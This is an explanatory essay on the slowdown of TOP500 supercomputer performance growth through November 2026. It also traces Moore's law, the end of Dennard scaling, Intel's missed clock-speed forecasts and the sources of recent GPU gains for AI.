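That expectation has held up less well since. Summit, an American machine, led both Linpack and HPCG, the more data-heavy benchmark, in June 2018, and LineShine led both in November 2026. *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018) reports that Summit ran HPCG at 2.93 petaFLOP/s. LineShine runs it at 22 petaFLOP/s, 7.5 times as fast, while the Linpack record rose 18-fold. The leading HPCG score therefore grew by a factor of 1.27 per year, and the leading Linpack score by 1.41. Linpack growth on the list now overstates what users with data-heavy programs have gained.

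### A thousandfold in 11 years, then a hundredfold

The two most quoted trend lines from the list track the performance of the first-ranked and 500th-ranked machines. The 500th is the better guide to the general trend, because a single purchase can decide first place for years. China's Tianhe-2, for instance, led in 2013, 2014 and 2015 at an unchanged 33.9 petaFLOP/s.

| Edition | Last machine | Growth factor per year since the row above | First machine | Growth factor per year since the row above |
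|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 0.422 gigaFLOP/s | | 59.7 gigaFLOP/s | |
| June 2008 | 9 teraFLOP/s | 1.94 | 1.0 petaFLOP/s | 1.91 |
| June 2015 | 165 teraFLOP/s | 1.52 | 33.9 petaFLOP/s | 1.65 |
| June 2018 | 716 teraFLOP/s | 1.63 | 122 petaFLOP/s | 1.53 |
| November 2026 | 2,857 teraFLOP/s | 1.18 | 2,198 petaFLOP/s | 1.41 |

The growth factors in the table use only the two ends of each period. The rates of 1.91 until 2008 and 1.55 afterwards come from curves that Strohmaier and colleagues fitted to all editions of the list up to 2015. They found the 1.91 rate for the top-ranked machine, the last-ranked machine and the average, but the 1.55 rate only for the last-ranked machine, because the average did not slow down until 2013.

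To find the cause of the slowdown, they split each machine's speed into the number of processors and the speed of each one. They counted sockets, the fittings that each hold one processor chip, because a chip can contain many processor cores. They used only machines that were new in their edition and had ordinary processors, leaving out those with accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). The growth factors multiply:

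- until 2008: 1.45 (speed per socket) × 1.29 (number of sockets) = 1.87
- after 2008: 1.45 (speed per socket) × 1.07 (number of sockets) = 1.55

The products are close to the growth factors fitted to the list, 1.91 and 1.55. Speed per socket grew at the same rate throughout, even though single cores stopped getting much faster, because manufacturers put more cores on each chip. Nearly all of the slowdown came from slower growth in the number of sockets. Until 2008, about two fifths of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from buying more processors for each new system, which buyers mostly stopped doing afterward.

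A large part of the list's thousandfold growth came from building larger machines, which depends on budgets, buildings and electricity. The list is therefore not a record of technical progress alone.

### Why buyers stopped adding processors

The break was hard to recognize at the time. According to The Next Platform (2019), the last-ranked machine on the June 2008 list fell only slightly short of the trend, and some observers later blamed the recession for the slowdown. But growth stayed slow long after the recession ended.

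In a talk on the June 2019 list, Strohmaier blamed the slowdown on the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors run faster without using more power per unit of chip area. He argued that companies own most of the machines near the bottom of the list and watch price-performance closely. When new computers offered less extra speed for the money than before, these companies kept their old ones or bought less powerful replacements. National laboratories, which own most of the largest machines, have fairly stable yearly budgets, so they could save for an extra year or two and buy a bigger machine. Since the largest machines dominate the list's total speed, the total stayed on its old trend until June 2013.

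Saving for longer can only postpone a slowdown. A laboratory that buys a machine every six years instead of every four has 50 percent more to spend on each one, but it would then have to wait nine years to get another 50 percent increase. Meanwhile, the gap in speed between the two groups of buyers' machines has widened. The fastest machine on the list was 141 times as fast as the slowest in 1993, about 110 times as fast in June 2008, and 770 times as fast in November 2026, when the top five machines supplied 38 percent of the list's total speed.

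Strohmaier's explanation is incomplete, because growth in speed per socket did not slow in 2008. The end of Dennard scaling could have held back the number of sockets only by making each one more expensive to buy, house or run. Feldman (2017) points to electricity in *TOP500 Meanderings*. The highest power draw on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017. A computing centre that already uses all the power its building can supply has to build a larger facility, wait for more efficient hardware or rent computing elsewhere. Feldman also noted that the average machine stayed on the list three times as long as in 2008, though he thought nobody had definitively established the cause of the slowdown.

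Feldman expected power use to limit the world to a handful of exascale machines, which run Linpack at one exaFLOP/s or more. Designers were aiming to keep each machine within 20 to 30 megawatts. His prediction has held, as the November 2026 list has five exascale machines, which draw between 15.8 and 42.2 megawatts each.

### Forecasts that held and forecasts that slipped

In 2003, when the list was ten years old, *TOP500 List's Twice-Yearly Snapshots of World's Fastest Supercomputers Develop Into Big Picture* fitted exponential curves to the performance of the fastest machine, the slowest machine and all 500 combined, and extended them to the end of the decade. Strohmaier, its author, expected a machine of 100 teraFLOP/s by 2005 and one of a petaFLOP/s towards 2010. IBM's BlueGene/L reached 281 teraFLOP/s in 2005, and Roadrunner passed a petaFLOP/s in 2008, slightly earlier than he expected.

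The next thousandfold step, to exascale, took longer. At the leading machines' growth factor of 1.89 a year, it should have taken just under 11 years and ended in the spring of 2019. According to Command Linux, the American machine Frontier became the first exascale computer on the list in May 2022, three years behind the trend. An unlisted machine may have reached exascale earlier, however. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports that China is known to have several machines of this class but had stopped taking part in the ranking.

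In 2015, Strohmaier and colleagues expected performance to grow a hundredfold over the next decade instead of a thousandfold, and to slow even more sharply once Moore's law faltered. Eleven years and five months later, the top-ranked machine was 65 times as fast as its 2015 counterpart, and the last-ranked machine was only 17 times as fast. Growth had slowed as they expected, but their hundredfold forecast was still too high.

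After three years, the forecast was still below the actual figure. Growth by a factor of 1.55 a year from 165 teraFLOP/s in June 2015 gives 614 teraFLOP/s for June 2018, when the actual figure was 716. The forecast became too high only after that.

The accuracy of the 2003 forecast is also a poor guide to how reliable the method is. If Strohmaier had repeated the exercise in June 2008, with five more years of steady growth in the data, he would have expected the last machine on the list to reach about 830 teraFLOP/s in 2015, five times the true figure. A close fit to past data shows how regular the growth has been, but it doesn't indicate when the trend will break.

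### The old trends extended to November 2026

The last-ranked machine on the November 2026 list runs at 2.857 petaFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Both of the older trends can now be checked against this result, over periods longer than many technology forecasts cover.

Start with June 2008, when a machine needed at least 9 teraFLOP/s to make the list, according to Perry, in *You'd Need a 1 Petaflop to Score #20 Rank*. There are 18.4 years between that edition and the latest one, so the trend of the first fifteen years gives

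9 teraFLOP/s × 1.91^18.4 ≈ 1.35 exaFLOP/s,

which is about 470 times too high. It is also almost exactly the speed of Frontier, now third on the list. Had the old growth continued, a machine like Frontier would be only just fast enough to appear on the list at all.

The slower trend gives a closer forecast. Growth by a factor of 1.55 a year from 165 teraFLOP/s in June 2015 gives about 24.6 petaFLOP/s, which is between eight and nine times too high. A machine of that speed now ranks among the top hundred. The speed of the last-ranked machine actually grew by a factor of 1.28 a year, doubling every 2.8 years instead of every 1.6 years as the forecast assumed.

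These differences carry over to the popular question of when a desktop computer will match one of today's supercomputers. Take a desktop machine of 300 gigaFLOP/s, the measured speed of the M4 Mac mini of 2024, and El Capitan, the American machine in second place, at 1.809 exaFLOP/s. El Capitan is about six million times as fast. The time needed to catch up is

years = ln(6.03 million) / ln(g),

where g is the yearly growth factor of desktop machines.

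| Growth factor per year | Taken from | Years needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.91 | The list until 2008 | 24 | 2049 |
| 1.55 | The last machine, 2008–2015 | 36 | 2060 |
| 1.28 | The last machine, 2015–2026 | 63 | 2088 |
| 1.18 | The last machine, 2018–2026 | 94 | 2119 |

The answers range from one generation to four, even though every rate comes from the same well-kept list. None of the rates was measured on desktop machines, and the rate of 1.48 between the iPad 2 and the Mac mini would give about 40 years. A forecaster who quotes a single date has therefore chosen which machines and which years to take the rate from, and each choice moves the date by decades.

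### Twenty-seven new machines

Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list are new, the fewest in any edition. About 160 were new in a typical edition in 2003, and about 190 on average up to 2012. The ten fastest machines are the same as in June, and the list's total speed has grown by 4.4 percent since then.

The organizers attribute this to AI companies rather than to slower technical progress, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). These companies buy so much hardware that memory and other components have become hard to get. The organizers cite an estimate that five large American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, much of it in huge clusters, and conclude that growth has moved to these "AI factories". Tom's Hardware adds that the vast majority of new hardware seems never to reach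 the ranking. AI clusters can run Linpack, and a few are ranked, including Microsoft's Eagle in seventh place, but most of their owners don't submit a result.

A shortage of parts can explain slow growth over half a year, but it is a weaker explanation for growth that averaged a factor of 1.18 a year for more than eight years. Many fast machines may have gone unlisted during that period, or the listed machines may really have improved more slowly.

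#### Machines that the list no longer covers

Chinese machines made up 41 percent of the list in June 2018. In November 2026 there were 18, or under 4 percent, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). China kept its computers, but The Next Platform (2025) reports that its national laboratories boycott the list, as does the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. LineShine entered the list in first place in June 2026, so the latest jump in the record also reflects a decision to submit.

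A rough calculation suggests that the missing Chinese machines account for some of the slowdown, but that growth would be far below a factor of 1.55 a year even with them. If China still had 41 percent of the places, all with machines above the current entry level, the rest of the world would fill 295 places, and the list would end at about the machine that now ranks 310th. In June 2026 the machine in 313th place ran at 4.66 petaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), while the last one ran at 2.66. With the higher figure, growth since 2018 is a factor of 1.26 a year instead of 1.18.

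The missing AI clusters could account for much more. If the trend of 1.55-fold growth a year had held, the last machine on the June 2026 list would have reached about 20 petaFLOP/s, but only about 110 listed machines were that fast. It would take about 390 unlisted machines of at least that speed to put the list back on trend. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reaches 317 petaFLOP/s in FP64 with just over 4,000 AI chips. At that rate, a machine of 20 petaFLOP/s would need about 260 such chips, and all 390 machines would need about 100,000.

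Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals that of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. A million AI chips would be enough to put the list back on its trend, even if their average FP64 speed were only a tenth of that of the chips in Lux. The hardware to do this very probably exists, though it is debatable whether part of a large data centre should count as a separate machine.

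#### Slower progress in the machines themselves

The machines on the list have also improved more slowly, as their energy efficiency shows. The most efficient machine of June 2018 delivered 18.4 gigaFLOP/s per watt on Linpack, and the most efficient one of November 2026 delivers 73.3, a fourfold gain, or a factor of 1.18 a year. The speed of the last machine on the list also rose fourfold in those years. The match is probably partly luck, since each efficiency figure comes from a single machine, but it is what one would expect if typical buyers replaced their computers without getting a larger power supply.

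The record holders' power draw rose from 8.8 megawatts for Summit to 42.2 for LineShine, nearly five times as much, while efficiency improved by a factor of 3.7. These two factors multiply to give the 18-fold gain in speed. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that gain came from the additional electricity.

Slow progress in FP64 also reflects chip designers' focus on the shorter formats that AI uses. SoftBank's CHIE-4, built with Nvidia's B200 chips, is 24.4 times as fast on the mixed-precision version of Linpack as on the standard one. The ratio is less than ten for El Capitan and 3.6 for LineShine, which has no accelerators. Lux has a peak of 40 exaFLOP/s in FP4, about 126 times its FP64 speed, but ranks 14th on the TOP500.

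The slowdown is therefore largely real for a laboratory that needs FP64 and has a fixed supply of electricity, but estimates of the world's total computing power based on the list show a slowdown largely because the list is incomplete. Performance on the list grew quickly until 2008 partly because buyers installed more processors every year. Most such buyers now build AI data centres, which a forecast based on the TOP500 leaves out.

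## Moore's law and the end of rising clock speeds

Processor chips in the TOP500's machines kept gaining speed after 2008 because manufacturers put more transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits, on each chip. Moore's law describes this growth in the number of transistors. Each transistor had also been getting faster under a separate rule, Dennard scaling. Around 2000, many forecasters treated the two as a single trend, but Dennard scaling later failed.

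### What Moore forecast in 1965 and 1975

A trade magazine asked Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to look ten years ahead. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, based his forecast on the cost per component. In a very simple circuit, the cost of the silicon and the package is divided among only a few components, so adding components makes each one cheaper. In a very complex circuit, defects spoil so many chips that each working component becomes more expensive. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a size in between, which Moore put at 50 components in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. This cheapest size had roughly doubled every year, and ten more doublings would bring it to about 65,000 components in 1975.

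Moore based his forecast on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He did check that the result was physically possible. With the precision manufacturers already had, 65,000 components would fit on a quarter of a square inch. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports nine doublings in the ten years instead of the ten he forecast, so the actual increase was about 500-fold, half of what he predicted.

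In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then a co-founder of Intel, explained why the number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, assuming it doubled every year. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed components 32 times more densely, which together accounted for a factor of 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to clever design, which had filled space once lost to insulation and wiring. The components in the newest memory chip already lay side by side, so he thought clever design could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the number of components to double only every two years by the end of the decade.

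Moore's own figures implied a slightly different forecast. A factor of 640 over 16 years is growth by a factor of 1.50 a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, and this slower growth should have begun as soon as the gains from cleverness ran out. Moore instead allowed five more years of yearly doubling. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) explains that he did so because he knew Intel was about to release larger memories of the same type. Those chips never reached the market, because stray particles from the packaging material corrupted the stored data. Growth slowed at once and stayed close to the trend he had calculated but not published. He said he would have done better to trust the calculation than his inside knowledge.

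### From an observation to an industry plan

Moore's law began as an observation about what was cheapest to make, but by the 1990s the industry was using it to plan. The American trade association published a roadmap with line widths for each generation up to 2010, and an international version followed. Such a schedule is useful because a new generation of chips needs new lithography machines (which project the circuit pattern onto the silicon), new materials and new design software, all in the same year. Toolmakers have no customers if they are two years early, and chip makers lose customers if they are two years late. Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002) reported that Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, thought the law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

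When firms coordinate to meet a target, their success is weak evidence for a law. The straight line on the chart shows partly that each step was possible and partly that companies were willing to pay for it, and it gives no information about steps that nobody can afford. The plan is still useful for short forecasts, since a firm that has ordered the machines for the next generation will probably build it. But a target alone cannot produce the result. Intel's goals for clock speed were as public as its goals for transistor numbers, yet it missed the clock speed goals by a wide margin.

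The cost of keeping to the plan was also growing exponentially. Moore recalled that a piece of production equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968 and expected the figure to reach $12 million before the end of the 1990s, doubling about every three years. In *The Future of Microprocessors*, Albert Yu (1996), who ran Intel's microprocessor business, gave the same rate for whole factories, from $200 million in 1986 to $2 billion in 1996, and called this "Moore's law 2". Extended by thirty years, the trend would put the cost of a factory at $2 trillion in 2026. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC priced its first three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion together, so this exponential trend did not hold either.

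Moore himself made fun of such extrapolations. In a 1995 talk, he extended the growth of chip sales, which had been about 0.1 percent of world output in 1986. If that growth continued, they would reach 1 percent around 2005, 10 percent around 2025, and all of world output by the middle of the century. In 2025 they were still below 1 percent. Moore expected that money, more than physics, would eventually determine how fast chips improved.

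### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

A transistor uses energy when it switches, because it has to charge the wires and other transistors connected to it. Their ability to hold charge is called capacitance. The power this takes is

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where frequency is the number of switching cycles per second, which the chip's clock sets.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out the effect of shrinking every dimension of a transistor, including the thickness of its insulating layer, and lowering the voltage by the same factor. The usual factor between generations was 1.4, roughly the square root of two. At that factor, the area of each part halves, but the insulation is 1.4 times thinner, so capacitance falls by a factor of only 1.4. The square of the voltage halves,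 and the transistor switches 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor is proportional to the product of these three quantities, so it halves. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so power per area, and therefore the heat to remove, stays the same.

| Effect of shrinking lengths by 1.4 | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage fixed | Voltage and frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.71 | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
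| Voltage² | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.71 |
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

If the voltage stays fixed, power per unit area doubles with each generation, which multiplies it by 32 over five generations. Even if the clock frequency also stays fixed, heat per unit area rises by 40 percent per generation, so designers have to run the chip more slowly or leave part of it switched off.

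The voltage had to stop falling because a transistor never turns off completely. It conducts once the control voltage passes a threshold, and below the threshold the current shrinks exponentially without reaching zero. Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that shrinking the transistor does not change this behaviour, which depends on temperature rather than size. Cooling the chip in proportion would have helped, but it would have upset the other scaling rules. In a worked example from *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, raising the threshold by 160 millivolts cuts the leakage a hundredfold, so lowering it by 80 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. In the 90-nanometre chips of the time, a fast circuit worked best with a threshold of about 180 millivolts. One more step of ideal scaling would have lowered the threshold to about 130 millivolts and raised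 each transistor's leakage more than fourfold. In a well-tuned design, leakage already used about 30 percent as much power as useful switching did.

Designers had also used up their power margin early. Horowitz and colleagues found that processors' power per area rose about 30-fold from the mid-1980s to 2005, although voltages had followed the ideal scaling rule fairly well since the mid-1990s. Clock frequency had doubled with each generation. Faster transistors accounted for a factor of 1.4, and the rest came from designs that did less work in each clock cycle.

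### Ten gigahertz by 2005

Intel's engineers made the best-documented forecasts of clock speed, and experience had taught them to predict high speeds. In 1989 they had predicted 250 megahertz for 2000, but the Pentium 4 came out that year at 1.5 gigahertz, six times as fast. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) told a conference of chip designers that the company had clearly underestimated what was possible.

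Around the time of the Pentium 4's release, Intel predicted that its 2005 processors would have at least 400 million transistors and run at 10 gigahertz on less than one volt, in a list reprinted in AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*. By Gelsinger's figures, clock speeds had risen 50-fold in the previous decade, or by a factor of 1.48 a year. Five more years at that rate would have taken the Pentium 4 from 1.5 to 10.6 gigahertz, so Intel's prediction almost exactly matched the past trend.

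Other Intel forecasts varied widely. Yu had forecast 4 gigahertz for 2006 in his 1996 article, and a few years later AFCEA's *Microprocessor Research Aims At Shattering Speed Records* quoted him predicting 10 gigahertz by 2011. Gelsinger predicted 20 to 30 gigahertz for 2010 in his conference paper and 30 in a speech reported by Route Fifty. He then told an audience in Tokyo to expect 15, according to IT World Canada. The 1999 edition of the industry's joint roadmap gave a much more cautious forecast of 4.15 gigahertz for 2005, as Design & Reuse (2001) reported.

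| Forecast | For the year | Gigahertz |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, 1996 | 2006 | 4 |
| Industry roadmap, 1999 | 2005 | 4.15 |
| Yu, quoted by AFCEA | 2011 | 10 |
| Intel's list in AnandTech | 2005 | 10 |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 2010 | 20 to 30 |
| Gelsinger, quoted by Route Fifty, 2002 | 2010 | 30 |
| Gelsinger in Tokyo, quoted by IT World Canada | 2010 | 15 |

The Pentium 4 never got past 3.8 gigahertz. The two oldest forecasts were nearly right, and the forecasters who had more years of data did worse. Intel's clock speeds had grown by a factor of about 1.65 a year between 1996 and 2000, and anyone who fitted a line through those years mistook a temporary surge for the long-term trend. Gelsinger attributed the 50-fold gain in the 1990s to a gain of about 13-fold from better manufacturing, multiplied by a 4-fold gain from changes in processor design. Those design changes cut the work done per clock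 cycle, which was a kind of cleverness in Moore's sense, and the opportunities for further cuts were running out in the same way.

The forecast of transistor numbers, however, came true. Intel's Pentium D of January 2006 had 376 million transistors, close to the 400 million Intel had forecast. Intel made both predictions in the same document, and both extended a long exponential trend, but only the one for clock speed depended on the voltage continuing to fall.

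Intel knew that power was a problem. Gelsinger's paper charts the power that processors would need by 2008 if trends continued, an amount he called too large for any practical use. He wrote that "business as usual" would not work, but still ended the paper with the forecast of 20 to 30 gigahertz. Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* reports Intel's warning that future chips with conventional transistors might give off as much power as a nuclear plant. The engineers probably expected to solve this problem because they had solved earlier ones. Joseph Schutz, an Intel design director quoted by AFCEA, said people had been raising the same worries for almost 15 years and that "We'll find a way to solve the problem." He expected clock speeds of about 6 gigahertz after five more generations.

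Forecasters who reasoned from physics had a firmer basis for their predictions. A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, cites a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, which concluded that leakage would stay fairly harmless until 2004. The trouble came at about that time, but the paper's guidelines only ran to 2004, so the date may simply reflect where they ended. Byte's *limits of computing* (1998) also worked from limits, and in 2011 its author was proud that his clock speed for 2010 had come within the right order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, which Gelsinger's forecast of 20 gigahertz would also meet.

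### Two cores instead of one fast one

In May 2004 Intel dropped two single-core processors it was developing, Tejas for desktop computers and Jayhawk for servers. Intel moved the engineers to other work and planned to switch most of its processors to two cores by 2005, according to Internet News' *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips*.

Intel denied that it had been forced to scrap Tejas and focus on dual-core processors. A spokeswoman quoted by Semiconductor Digest (2004) described the decision as "reprioritizing our resources", and another representative told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties had nothing to do with it, although reports had put the new chips' power consumption above that of the already hot Prescott model. An analyst in R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* wondered whether two cores had begun to look better or the alternative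 worse. The New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) reported that Intel had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall", and quoted IBM's Bernard Meyerson as saying that "Classical scaling is dead." Intel later also cancelled its fastest planned Pentium 4. As Gruener noted in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, this ended a 25-year run in which clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold. The second cancellation makes the thermal explanation hard to doubt.

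The power formula explains how a second core could raise performance without raising power use. A core that runs at 80 percent of its former speed can also run at roughly 80 percent of its former voltage, so it uses 0.8³, or about half, of the power. Two such cores do 1.6 times the work for about the same power. Using the extra transistors to build one larger core brings a smaller gain. Gelsinger cited his colleague Fred Pollack's rule of thumb that doubling a core's area makes it only about 1.4 times as fast.

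Only programs that can divide their work get the 1.6-fold gain. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, 4 cores speed it up 3.1-fold and 32 cores 7.8-fold, and no number of cores can speed it up tenfold. A faster clock had sped up nearly every program without any effort from programmers. After 2004, the second link of the argument, continued growth, still held for transistors, but programmers had to do some of the work of turning them into capability that chip makers had done before.

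Hennessy (2019), a computer scientist at Stanford, estimates that microprocessors became about a million times faster in 40 years. Clock speeds rose from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz, a factor of about 1,300, which is about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from processing numbers with more bits, executing several instructions at once and using up to 32 cores. Clock speeds have hardly risen since. In 2019 The Next Platform gave about 5 gigahertz as the practical upper limit, and Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. If clock speeds had kept growing as they did from 1979 to 2004, they would now exceed a thousand gigahertz.

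According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted without Dennard scaling. But transistor counts kept growing for two decades after Dennard scaling failed, which suggests that this claim is too strong and that chips can keep gaining transistors without it, as long as designers hold clock speeds steady and keep many transistors idle at any moment.

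### What has slowed by 2026

The slowdown has since spread to other quantities, though unevenly. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production with its "2-nanometre" process, N2, at the end of 2025. Such names no longer correspond to a physical dimension. For a process in this class, the international device roadmap of 2021 expected neighbouring transistor gates to be 45 nanometres apart and the finest wires to be 20 nanometres apart.

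| Quantity | In the decades of fast scaling | Recently |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 50-fold in the 1990s | 1.6-fold from 2004 to 2024 |
| Transistors per area | 2-fold per generation | About 1.5-fold in all from N5 (2020) to N2 (2025) |
| Cost per transistor | Halved about every 18 months, 1960–1995 | Roughly flat, possibly rising |
| On-chip memory (SRAM) | Shrank along with other circuits | No smaller from N5 to N3E, about a tenth denser in N2 |
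| Energy per operation | Fell 2.8-fold per generation under ideal scaling | Falls 1.3- to 1.4-fold per generation |

The density figure comes from TSMC's own comparisons, in which N3E is about 1.3 times as dense as N5, and N2 about 1.15 times as dense as N3E, for a typical mix of circuits. Doubling every two years would have increased density more than sixfold over the same period. Logic circuits still shrink noticeably, but SRAM, the fast memory that holds data close to the cores, hardly shrinks and takes up a large part of a modern chip. This matters for AI, where processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

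Cost is harder to establish because manufacturers keep their prices private. Press reports have put the price of an N2 wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, at around $30,000 and that of a previous-generation wafer at around $20,000. If both figures are right, a transistor in N2 costs about 30 percent more than one in the previous generation, at least until the process matures. The ten-million-fold fall in cost that Moore described in 1995 would then have ended.

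Energy per operation still falls with every generation, but much less than it used to. This energy equals capacitance times voltage squared, so ideal scaling cut it by a factor of 2.8 per generation. TSMC promises 25 to 30 percent less power for N2 at the same speed. Five generations at the old rate reduced the energy 180-fold, while five at the new rate would reduce it only four- to sixfold. For anyone with a fixed supply of electricity, this is probably the most important of the five slowdowns.

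TSMC and Intel forecast similarly steady progress for the next steps, at a fraction of the old rate. TSMC has announced that A16, which supplies power through the back of the chip to free space for wiring on the front, will have up to 10 percent more density and use 15 to 20 percent less power than an improved N2. A14, planned for 2028, is supposed to have about 20 percent more logic density than N2. Intel claims that its 18A process has 30 percent more density and up to 15 percent more performance per watt than its previous one.

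Growth in transistors per product has held up much better. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors and its B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, a doubling every 2.1 years. But the B200 joins two large chips in one package, and the doubling time per chip is 2.9 years. Joining chips lets a manufacturer sell more silicon as one device, but the customer still pays for all of the silicon and the electricity it uses.

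### Eighteen times as many researchers

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that keeping up the doubling took about 18 times as many "effective" researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They calculated the number of effective researchers by dividing the research spending of the companies involved by the wages of skilled workers.

Their model is simple:

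growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

The growth rate stayed about the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher's contribution to growth must have fallen to an eighteenth of what it had been, a decline of nearly 7 percent a year. If the industry had stopped adding researchers and productivity had kept falling at that rate, the growth rate would have halved in about ten years.

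Research effort per doubling is a useful measure for a forecaster who extends an exponential, because the forecast depends on achieving the next doubling. But it leaves out some of what researchers accomplished. A doubling in 1971 added a few thousand transistors to a chip, and a doubling in 2014 added billions, so in absolute terms researchers had become vastly more productive. The companies' spending also paid for improvements that do not show up in density, such as lower power consumption.

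The finding means that a straight line on a logarithmic chart may depend on another exponential trend that the chart leaves out, in this case research effort, which doubled about every ten years. Such growth can last a long time in an industry that is still small, but it has to end when the industry's sales stop growing fast enough to pay for it. Moore made the same point with his joke about world output.

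### Whether the law is over

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared Moore's law dead in 2022 while answering complaints about the price of new graphics cards. He had an obvious interest in blaming his suppliers, but like Moore, he argued from cost. Wafers had become much more expensive, he said, so buyers could no longer expect the same performance for less money every year. Hennessy had made a similar point three years earlier, adding that transistors now cost money even when they are not in use.

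Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2020 that future gains would have to come from software, algorithms and specialised hardware. To show how large the gains could be, they multiplied two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. A simple Python program took about seven hours. After they rewrote it in a faster language, divided the work among the cores, arranged it to suit the chip's memory and used the chip's special instructions, it took less than half a second, more than 60,000 times as fast. Few programs are as wasteful or as easy to improve, and each improvement can be made only once. Leiserson and colleagues expected such gains to be irregular and to diminish, whereas smaller transistors had benefited everyone at a predictable pace.

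People who think Moore's law can continue can point to many earlier predictions of its end that proved wrong. Moore said in 1995 that he had learned not to predict an insurmountable roadblock, since he and others had wrongly expected one at a line width of one micrometre. He still saw no way for conventional optics to get past 0.18 micrometres. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* put the shortest workable transistor channel at about 100 nanometres. An Intel researcher worried in 1999 that going below 100 nanometres faced problems with "no known solutions", according to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted in Mind Matters' *Is Moore's Law Over?* Manufacturers went below 100 nanometres within a few years.

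These predictions assumed particular designs, which engineers could change. The National Academies' figure, for example, held only for one type of transistor with a particular insulating layer and evenly treated silicon, and engineers got past it by changing the design. Ray Kurzweil infers from such cases that, as a rule, new technologies replace exhausted ones. But the limit on voltage was also predicted from physics, and after twenty years of work engineers have only softened it. Dennard, Cai and Kumar revised the scaling rules to assume that voltage stays constant and leakage sets the limit. Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust any exact date for the end of progress, but they do not make the old rate likely to return.

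Much of the dispute over whether Moore's law has ended is about what to count. Moore originally counted the components on a chip at the lowest cost per component, and by that measure the law has probably ended or is close to ending. If we count transistors in a package instead, it is nearly on schedule. AI forecasters usually want to know how much useful arithmetic a chip will do, rather than either of these counts.

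### Where a thousandfold gain came from

On that measure, progress has been much faster than Moore's law. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2023 that single Nvidia GPUs had become about a thousand times faster at running AI models over ten years. He split the gain into its sources, as Moore had done in 1975.

| Source | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter and simpler number formats | 16 | 40% |
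| Instructions that each do more work | 12.5 | 37% |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero (sparsity) | 2 | 10% |

The largest factor comes from replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones. The circuitry needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, much as multiplying by hand takes one step for each pair of digits. Numbers a quarter as long therefore need about a sixteenth of the circuitry. Nvidia has since moved to 4 bits, which could bring another factor of two to four. Two bits would allow only four possible values per number, so there is little room left to shorten them further.

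More powerful instructions reduce the energy a chip uses to fetch and decode instructions before it does any arithmetic. By Dally's figures, this overhead was about 20 times the energy of the arithmetic itself for a simple multiplication and addition. Newer GPUs have instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, for which the overhead is only about a fifth of the arithmetic energy. Removing the remaining overhead would make the chip at most 1.2 times as efficient, so more powerful instructions cannot repeat their 12.5-fold gain. Further gains from sparsity are uncertain. Developers could set more than half of a model's weights to zero, but this may make its answers worse, and many developers do not use the existing sparsity feature.

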